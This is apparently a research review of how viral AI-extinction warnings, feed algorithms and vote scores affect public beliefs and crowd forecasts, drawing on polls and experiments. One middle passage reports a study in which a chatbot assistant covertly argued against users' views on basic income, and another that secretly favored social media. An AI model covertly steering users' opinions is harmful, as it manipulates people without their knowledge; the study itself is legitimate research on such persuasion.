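The February figure is from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the September figure is from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The two YouGov polls asked similar questions less than a month apart and differed by six points, so a six-point change between two pollsters would prove very little.

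National polls could also easily miss a real effect. Suppose 50 million American adults read Coxon's thread and one in ten of them changed their answer to a poll question because of it. There are roughly 270 million adults in the country, so the national figure would move by less than 2 points, which is within the AP-NORC poll's margin of error of 2.9 points. These results make a huge shift in general attitudes unlikely, but the thread could still have changed the minds of several million people.

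Other September polls are less useful for measuring change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in a poll from September 18–21, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people. Even then, 52% told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting by themselves, which was the main danger in Coxon's warning.

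All of these polls came out within about a month of the thread, and none included interviews from October or later, so they can't show whether any new worry lasted through the autumn. Repeating the Politico or Quinnipiac survival question in the winter would be a much better test.

### Three years of polls on extinction

Viral warnings about extinction are older than any of these four cases. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found on April 3 of that year that 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a widely reported statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. When YouGov repeated the question in November, the figure was 43%.

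So worry was slightly lower six months after that statement than before it. The April figure may already have been high, because the poll came less than two weeks after another famous open letter, which called for a six-month pause in AI development. Worry seems to have kept falling. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* summarizes a late-2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used almost the same wording and found 36% concerned, though a different pollster may have run it.

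In Britain, by contrast, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a sudden 10-point rise in the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking. YouGov connected the rise to both ChatGPT and the extinction warnings. The question asked people to pick the biggest threats, so AI's share could also have risen because other dangers seemed less pressing. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reports growing worry, but such a general rise can't be tied to any particular warning.

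People who know AI well tend to worry more about extinction. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Yet experience with AI seems to make general attitudes less negative. In a survey from February and March 2026 reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 34% of heavy users rated AI negatively, compared with 46% of non-users. Using a chatbot may reassure people about the things they can test, but they can't test whether AI will cause extinction. Heavy users may also follow AI news more closely and see more of the viral warnings.

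### Liberals and conservatives move apart

The clearest long-term change is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. The latest figures are 61% and 44%. Because the comparison begins in 2023, it can't show how much of the liberals' 19-point rise happened before Coxon's thread, or even before *AI 2027*. If worry fell in both groups in 2024, as the 36% figure suggests, conservatives may also have become more worried since then, without exceeding their 2023 level.

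If the warnings had persuaded everyone equally, opinion would have shifted in both groups. Perhaps liberals saw more of these warnings, or trusted them more. Politicians may also have influenced how people responded. President Trump has played down fears of AI, which gives his supporters a reason to discount the warnings that is unrelated to online voting or feeds. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, so most Trump voters disagreed with him to some extent.

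Polls on AI's speed suggest a similar split. Around the beginning of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's late September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. The gap between the parties was 5 points in the first poll and 22 in the second, though the national totals were almost identical, at 65% and 64%. Differences in pollster and wording could account for some of the change. If the rest is real, worry rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans during the months when the most widely seen AI warning so far appeared, with little effect on the national total.

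## What experiments show about exposure and belief

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign who sees a warning, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from what they saw. The drawback is a lack of realism, because most participants are paid to read something they might otherwise have scrolled past.

### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI warnings, which were three online surveys conducted from February to June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

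In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

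In the first survey, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the increase was 0.25 points. These increases are 6% to 7% of the four-point range between the lowest and highest possible answers. The third survey also used a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. That result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing.

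Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone who learned that a danger was possible could give a higher answer without thinking it any more probable. They noticed this after the first survey and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. But the regression results they report for those two questions cover only immediate harms. Their firmest finding is therefore that a few headlines make people somewhat more willing to believe AI could cause a catastrophe, which is only part of risk perception.

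The surveys mainly tested a common complaint about such headlines, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. They found no consistent sign of this. In the first survey, people who read about catastrophe also gave slightly higher ratings to AI's capability to cause immediate harms. The one worrying result came from the second, where these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. The larger third survey found a small change in the opposite direction that could easily be chance.

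*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, treats this as evidence against distraction in individual readers. It adds that dramatic warnings might still affect which problems regulators and funders work on, an effect that a survey of the public can't measure.

In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is more surprising because existential harms include the possible end of humanity. A ten-point scale may be a poor way to measure how serious people think something is.

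The effects may also be short-lived. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up survey, so it is unknown whether the headlines still affected participants' answers a day later. And since the control group read nothing, part of the increase may have come from AI risk being fresh in participants' minds when they answered.

### Longer warnings

A headline gives people little reason to change their minds, so a longer text might do more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI, and kept the answers of the 97 who passed a comprehension test. Afterwards, these readers thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe.

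The evidence for the first change was overwhelming. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't, though this ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the shift. For safety testing, the ratio was about 37. Readers became more pessimistic about AI in general, but there was little or no change in whether they expected AI to replace human workers, and the result for fear of losing control over AI, one of the best-known arguments for pessimism, was inconclusive.

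The other 718 participants read neutral articles that described AI in either human or mechanical terms. For example, one version said that nobody understands how AI models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little difference to participants' views. Hou and colleagues suggest that what a text says may matter more than its style. If so, a calm post giving a 50% chance of mass unemployment might change more minds than a vivid one giving 10%. However, calling layoffs a bloodbath is a much bigger change in style than saying a model "thinks".

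In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, at a public event at Harvard that lasted about an hour. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI. After his talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

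The median exaggerates how much people changed. Attendees chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The median for the 89 people who completed both surveys is the 45th-highest answer, so a few people crossing the 60% line could raise it by 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Attendees also had to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, so their answers aren't estimates of the overall likelihood of extinction.

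People who knew less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

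The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, which is too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing.

Self-selection limits whom these results apply to. Everyone had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The Harvard data can't show whether a typical audience would be harder to persuade because it is less receptive, or easier because more of its members are new to the arguments.

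Without a control group, we also can't be sure what produced the change even among the people who attended. Some may have raised their answers because, after an hour in the room, that seemed to be the expected response. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unimpressed left early, the results would overstate how persuasive the talk was. A comparison group that took the same surveys before and after a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers change without this talk.

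Careless answering can't explain the whole result. It should move people in both directions, but 29 people raised their estimates and only six lowered them. The event probably changed some answers, but it is unknown whether those people still held their new views a week later. A further limitation is that Soares was evaluating his own talk.

### Concern without action

A warning can make people more worried without making them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

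Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. According to the abstract, it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people push away reminders of death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and care more about dangers they can relate to their own lives. The test doesn't show whether any of these explanations is right. It also can't show that warnings of extinction have no effect, because people had to pick one message as the least compelling even if they found all four alarming. People are also not very good at predicting what will move them to act. The group's interviews suggest that those who worried most about jobs often saw retraining as their personal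 responsibility, unconnected to politics.

The researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. They may have written better messages on some themes than others. One mental health message did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme.

They also cite search data as evidence that warnings of extinction hadn't interested many people. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement by researchers and executives, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides involving chatbots. These searches predate the viral warnings of 2026. The audience for Jacob Coxon's thread shows that warnings of extinction can attract enormous attention, but not that they lead to petitions or phone calls. On this evidence, a story about one teenager's suicide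 might do more to bring about regulation than a forecast of extinction, even if the forecast gets more votes.

### Changing the whole feed

Each experiment described so far tested a text that researchers picked. A feed may also influence people through hundreds of posts that they barely notice individually. Researchers have tested this by changing how platforms rank posts, but they measured political attitudes and emotions, not beliefs about AI.

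For several years the best evidence suggested that feeds didn't change people's beliefs. During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics switch some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings toward the other party had not changed significantly. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarizes related trials in which reducing reshared posts, or posts from politically like-minded sources, didn't change attitudes either.

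But switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching X's algorithm on and off in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the newest-first feed, so the algorithmic feed was a change for them.

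The table shows differences in percentage points between people who switched feeds and similar people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
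| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which would take an average person to about the 55th percentile on a bell curve. Switching it on had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

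Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and kept seeing their posts after returning to a newest-first feed. This could easily happen with AI. Someone who follows three prominent AI pessimists after a viral thread, or three people who mock them, will keep seeing those accounts' posts under any ranking rule.

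Another possible reason for the asymmetry is that the people who had been using the newest-first feed, a minority who had avoided X's default setting, respond to an algorithm differently from everyone else. Their results are also less precise because there were only about 1,200 of them.

The X study can't show which posts changed people's minds, because the algorithm changed many things at once. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) varied exposure to only one kind of post. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic behavior. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension spent a week moving these posts down the feed for some people and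 adding more of them for others.

People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The true effects could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice these estimates. The estimated effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

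Emotions changed more, but apparently not for long. In short surveys within the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. Sadness moved the same way by about 4 points. At the end of the trial, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in the emotions people reported having felt on social media over the past week.

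The small lasting effects fit the small-effect view fairly well, at least for politics. Most Americans have had decades to form an opinion of the other party, but many have only recently started thinking about whether AI could threaten humanity. New opinions are probably easier to change, as the Harvard newcomers suggest, so the same feed might have a larger effect on beliefs about AI. Someone could test this by using Piccardi's extension to move dramatic AI predictions up or down. This would be difficult because these posts are rare in most feeds, whereas hostile political posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw in Piccardi's trial.

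### Slow influence and one open argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) used a chatbot to compare gradual, hidden influence directly with a single open attempt to persuade. The researchers recruited registered voters in three states, paid them to use a custom-built assistant, and after four weeks randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

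For one group, the assistant secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when a conversation gave it a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or personal finances. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end of the eight weeks, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

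Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by about 21.

One reason is that the hidden arguments rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the people in that group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the average effect on them was

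$$\frac{0.034}{0.60} \approx 0.057 \text{ standard deviations}$$

That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure can't be the only explanation. The assistant usually mentioned basic income only in passing, while the open conversation was entirely about it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that ordinary survey experiments overstate how much chatbots persuade people in real life, because participants can't avoid the topic. The same criticism applies to experiments that pay people to read headlines about extinction. But the gap between the laboratory and real life may be smaller for social feeds, because a feed can show a post about AI to someone who never asked about it, while the chatbot could raise a topic only when it fit the conversation.

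A viral warning partly resembles both treatments. Its argument is open, as in the single conversation, but it can't address a reader's particular doubts, and most people who see it probably spend a few seconds on it. Months of slightly more alarming posts would be closer to the hidden arguments. Neither number can be applied to Reddit or X, but the contrast suggests that one memorable argument could matter more than a long series of passing mentions.

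The experiment also offers rare evidence of how long such changes last. In a side test, Velez and colleagues had people discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favored it. Participants' views of social media became 0.17 standard deviations more positive, and about 60% of that change remained three weeks later. The 21-point shift, however, comes from answers people gave immediately after the conversation, so some of it may have faded.

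### Misjudging what other people believe

A reader can dismiss a popular prediction and still conclude that many other people believe it. Votes may affect readers' beliefs about what others think more than their beliefs about the prediction itself, because a score directly reflects other people's reactions.

In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues studied how people misjudge others' outrage on Twitter. They asked users how outraged they felt when writing their messages, then asked other people to judge the outrage in the same messages. They found that the observers saw more intense outrage than the writers reported. The error was larger among people who spent more time learning about politics on social media.

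In follow-up experiments, people who overestimated individuals' outrage also overestimated the group's. They came to think that group members disliked their opponents more, held more extreme views and considered hostility more normal. In Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023), Brady advises people who see inflammatory posts to remember that these don't always reflect how the average person in their network feels.

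An angry discussion about AI could mislead people in the same way. If feeds favor anger, as the Twitter audit found, and readers also overestimate how angry each writer was, the two errors add up. Readers might believe that the public is furious about AI when most people are only uneasy.

People seem to underestimate how positive others are about AI. Participants did so consistently in an online survey and three laboratory experiments with about 1,070 people in total, and this made them less willing to adopt AI themselves. People could get the same impression from news coverage or from colleagues who complain about AI but use it anyway, so social media may not be the cause.

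Mistakes about other people's views on AI are much easier to measure than mistakes about AI itself. Nobody yet knows the right probability of an AI catastrophe, but polls already show roughly how many people fear one. Researchers could ask frequent and infrequent Reddit users what share of Americans worry that AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac put that share at 73% in September. If frequent users guessed 95% and infrequent users 75%, this would be evidence of distortion. It wouldn't prove that Reddit caused the error, but an experiment that varied vote counts could.

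### The missing experiment: one claim, two scores

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same prediction about AI with either a high or a low score and then measured whether they believed it. Such an experiment would connect the research on voting to the research on belief. The experiments with planted votes measured later votes, and Hogg and Lerman measured recommendations, but people can recommend a prediction without thinking it will come true.

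A high score could change a community's beliefs in two ways, by showing the post to more people and by making it more convincing to those who see it. Suppose 5% of a forum's members see a prediction when its score is low, and it raises their estimates by 2 points on average. With a high score, 60% see it and their estimates rise by 3 points. The forum's average estimate goes up by 0.1 points in the first case and 1.8 in the second. The difference of 1.7 points divides into

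$$\underbrace{(0.60 - 0.05) \times 2}_{\text{more readers: } 1.1} + \underbrace{0.60 \times (3 - 2)}_{\text{more convincing: } 0.6}$$

Sites can measure how many people see a post, but only an experiment can show how much the score itself adds to its persuasiveness.

To test how a post's score affects belief, researchers could first ask participants to estimate several things, including the chance that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs by 2030. A week later, they would randomly divide participants into four groups. One group would see an unrelated Reddit post, and the other three would see a post predicting those job losses, with its score hidden, a score of 12, or a score of 4,800. The post's author, comments and position on the page would be the same for all three. Participants would then give new estimates, say how serious the losses would be, and guess what share of Americans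 expect them.

Comparing the unrelated post with the prediction whose score is hidden would measure the effect of exposure. Comparing a score of 12 with a score of 4,800 would measure social influence on beliefs rather than votes. The researchers could avoid deception by saving a real post when its score was 12 and again when it reached 4,800, then telling participants when they recorded each score.

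The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a standard test needs roughly

$$\text{people per group} = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect as large as that of the open conversation about basic income would require about 120 people per group. An effect the size of that from switching on X's algorithm would require about 1,100, and one as small as that from eight weeks of hidden arguments would require about 13,600. Using the estimates from the first week could cut these numbers by more than half if people's answers are fairly stable. The researchers should plan for a small effect because they would be testing only what a score adds to a post.

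The same test should include a post dismissing the danger to jobs. If high scores made both posts more convincing, votes would push each community further toward whatever it already liked, and that result could support either the exaggeration view or the muting view. Participants should answer again a month later, because a change that disappears overnight would matter little to public opinion.

Even a lasting change in belief wouldn't show whether votes had made anyone less accurate. To test that, researchers would need to include posts with predictions that can soon be checked, such as whether a particular AI model will pass a certain score on a published test within three months. They could then compare whether people who saw high vote scores ended up closer to the truth than people who saw low ones. They would need dozens of such predictions, because a crowd could upvote the right answer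 to one or two by luck.

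## Whether forecasters who see each other's answers do worse

Unlike voting sites, forecasting sites check predictions against what happens. Voters face no penalty for upvoting a post that turns out to be wrong, but a forecaster who gives a 90% chance to something that doesn't happen gets a bad score, even if everyone else agreed at the time. One common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower scores are better. That 90% forecast would score 0.81, compared with 0.01 if the event had happened. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

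Scoring gives people a reason to disagree with a crowd they think is wrong, but also to copy one they think is right. Many forecasting sites show people the crowd's current answer before they give their own. Copying it can make each forecaster more accurate but the crowd less accurate.

### Why averaging works and what defeats it

Suppose 100 people estimate the share of companies that will use AI agents next year, and each is typically off by 20 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, some guess too high and others too low, and most of the error cancels. The average will typically be off by only 2 points. But people who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes, and those don't cancel. If the errors have variance *s*² and any two people's errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average of *n* forecasts is

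$$\frac{s^2\,[1 + (n-1)r]}{n}$$

With 100 people and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to 0.109*s*². The typical error is 6.6 points instead of 2, and averaging about nine independent forecasters would do equally well. The table shows how many independent forecasters would match a crowd at different correlations.

| Size of crowd | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
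| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

When forecasters' errors are correlated, adding more people soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.1, the average of even a million forecasts is no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant bias at all. If everyone guesses 15 points too high, the average is also 15 points too high. Almaatouq and colleagues note that the usual statistical argument for crowds assumes that neither problem exists (*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence on the wisdom of the crowd*, 2022).

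People can make related errors without ever seeing each other's answers. A thousand forecasters who have all read the same viral essay about AI may be wrong in the same direction, and hiding their forecasts from each other won't fix that.

Seeing other people's answers can also help, because badly informed forecasters may move toward better answers and reduce *s*². The crowd's average improves only if the fall in *s*² outweighs the rise in *r*. For example, suppose that copying halves the variance of individual errors among 100 people but raises the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3. The variance of the average rises from 0.109 to 0.154 times the original *s*², so the average gets worse even though individual forecasts improve.

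### Laboratory crowds

The best-known evidence against sharing answers is a 2011 study by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their answers several times. Some saw the average of other people's answers, some saw all the answers, and a control group saw none. When people saw others' answers, their own answers became more similar, but the average didn't become more accurate.

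Lorenz and colleagues describe two further problems. First, the truth ends up near the edge of the crowd's answers, or outside them. Suppose five advisers estimate 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 when the right answer is 45. Anyone reading the list can see that 45 is possible. If they talk and settle on 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34, the average is still 30, but 45 now looks impossible. Second, people became more confident as they converged, but no more accurate. Both problems would matter to someone who judges how uncertain the future is by how much AI forecasters disagree.

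In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a control group, a decentralized network in which everyone had the same number of connections, or a centralized network in which everyone could see one particular person's answers. Their conclusion was more hopeful, because the average answer in decentralized networks became more accurate after people saw each other's answers.

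This happened because people with better answers tended to revise them less. Say the right answer is 100 and three people guess 40, 60 and 95, for an average of 65. If each moves halfway toward the average of the other two, the group's average stays at 65. But if the person who guessed 95 is more confident and moves only a tenth of the way, the guesses become 58.75, 63.75 and 90.5, and the average rises to 71.

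In centralized networks, the group moved toward whatever the central person believed. That helps if the central person's answer is on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and hurts if it isn't. Centola later went further, writing in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022) that centralization is "the key network property" behind the wisdom of crowds. Social media is highly centralized, because a few accounts have millions of followers. A discussion of AI timelines on X probably resembles the centralized groups more than the decentralized ones, so its accuracy may depend heavily on whether a few famous people are right.

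*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models people as particles that pull on each other, argues that whether influence helps or harms overall is an "ill-defined" question, because the answer depends on how accurate and how varied the crowd's first guesses are. Almaatouq and colleagues reanalyzed data from four experiments and also traced the conflicting results to differences in people's initial estimates.

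Extreme guesses probably explain some of this. Someone who guesses ten times as high as everyone else is likely to revise a lot after seeing the other answers, and that alone can pull the average back toward the truth. Forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone can be this extreme, because one person may say 2028 and another 2300. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so sharing them helps less in this way.

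### Hiding the consensus on Estimize

Laboratory questions have answers that somebody already knows. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) instead studied real forecasts on Estimize, a website where financial professionals, students and others predict companies' earnings per share. Users could view a page showing the current consensus and everyone's individual forecasts. Da and Huang used web logs to identify who had viewed that page for more than five seconds before forecasting.

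People who looked relied less on their own information and were slightly more accurate. Yet the average of their forecasts was worse. Across 2,127 earnings announcements, the average of the people who hadn't looked was closer to the truth 59% of the time. To explain how both can be true, Da and Huang use an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

$$\text{crowd's squared error} = \text{average squared error of individuals} - \text{diversity}$$

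Diversity here is the average squared distance between each forecast and the consensus. Suppose a company will earn 10 cents a share. One analyst forecasts 6 cents and another privately expects 12. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. Subtracting the diversity of 9 gives the crowd's squared error, 1. If the second analyst sees the first forecast and lowers their own to 10, they are now right, and the average individual squared error falls from 10 to 8. But diversity falls from 9 to 4, so the crowd's squared error rises from 1 to 4. The crowd did better before because the second analyst's excessive optimism offset the first one's pessimism.

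People who look at the consensus may differ from people who don't, so in 2015 Da and Huang ran experiments with Estimize in which the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen people. They paired each of these "blind" forecasts with one that a user with full access made within 24 hours. The blind consensus was closer to the truth for 62 of 103 announcements. If either consensus were equally likely to be closer each time, a margin that large would occur by chance about one time in 40. Da and Huang report a probability below 1 in 10,000, which looks too small for this result.

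In a pilot covering 13 companies, users who forecast without seeing other people's answers could revise their forecasts once the site revealed them. The consensus of their first forecasts was more accurate than the consensus of their revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the ten improvements were tiny. For Apple, the two consensus forecasts missed by 7.44 and 7.45 cents a share. The largest difference was for the drug company Gilead, where revising helped by about 3 cents. Averaged over all 13 companies, both missed by about 23 cents, so hiding the answers didn't reduce the average error in this small sample.

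Because of these results, Estimize changed its site in November 2015 so that users could see others' forecasts only after giving their own. Its consensus had been more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiments, and this rose to 64% in the year after the change. The site may have improved for other reasons, although Da and Huang found that the improvement remained when they compared forecasts with similar numbers of contributors. The improvement was smaller for announcements with more than 30 forecasts.

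Blind users weren't completely independent, because they could still see the Wall Street consensus. That may have kept people with little information from guessing wildly, so a site that hid the consensus too could do worse.

Da and Huang also ranked users by influence, applying Google's method for ranking web pages to data on who viewed whose forecasts. Influential users were no more accurate than others, but the final consensus tended to move in their direction. When they were too optimistic early on, later forecasts often failed to correct the error. Becker and colleagues had found the same weakness in centralized networks, and Da and Huang's results show it among people with a reputation to protect.

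### Teams that explain their reasons

The strongest evidence for letting forecasters talk comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that accuracy improved when forecasters received training, worked in teams, or joined groups of the top 2%, whom the project called superforecasters. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, has put the gain from teamwork at 23%. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review by AI Impacts, ranks collaboration fourth among 15 things associated with success, behind past performance, frequent updating and time spent thinking.

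Team members discussed their reasons as well as their numbers. Forecasters who see only that others say 30% can either move toward 30% or ignore it. Reading the reasons can give them a new fact to weigh, such as that the election commission has already postponed the vote twice.

But the project's results contradict Da and Huang's less directly than they seem to, because seeing other forecasts also made individuals on Estimize more accurate, and only the average got worse. To show that teams help crowds, researchers would have to compare the average of many teams' forecasts with the average of the same number of people working alone. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) report that the project beat the crowd's simple average, but they credit teams along with training, the selection of talented forecasters and better methods of combining forecasts, so it is unclear how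 much teamwork alone would have helped.

The setting may also have mattered, because a team that expects a score has a reason to welcome someone who points out a mistake.

### Random trades on Manifold

In a prediction market, people forecast by trading. A "yes" share pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.60 suggests a probability of about 60%. Everyone sees the price, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can profit by correcting it. If this correction works well, a random trade's effect on the price should soon fade.

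*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) tested this on Manifold, a site with about 10,000 active users. Its currency couldn't be exchanged for cash, but users could turn it into charity donations at 100 units to the dollar. From December 2023 to April 2024, the researchers randomly chose, for each of 817 markets, whether to buy "yes" shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, buy "no" shares until it fell by 5, or do nothing. Many of the questions were about AI and how fast it would develop.

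The trades created a 10-point gap between the "yes" and "no" markets. The table shows how much of it remained. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Time since the trade | Remaining gap | Likely range | Share of the gap gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |

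After two months, a typical market was still nearly 3 points away from where it would have been. Most of the correction in the first month came in the first week. The effect was larger and lasted longer than economists expected. In an earlier experiment at racetracks, the effects of large bets disappeared within about 20 minutes, although the experimenter canceled those bets before the race.

Busy markets recovered faster. For most features below, Rasooly and Rozzi split the markets at the median and compared the gaps after a week. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the feature had no effect.

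| Feature of the market | Gap with more | Gap with less | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the past 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 4% |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 6% |
| Comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7% |
| Same question on Metaculus (yes or no) | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10% |
| Total trading | 6.9 | 8.1 | 19% |

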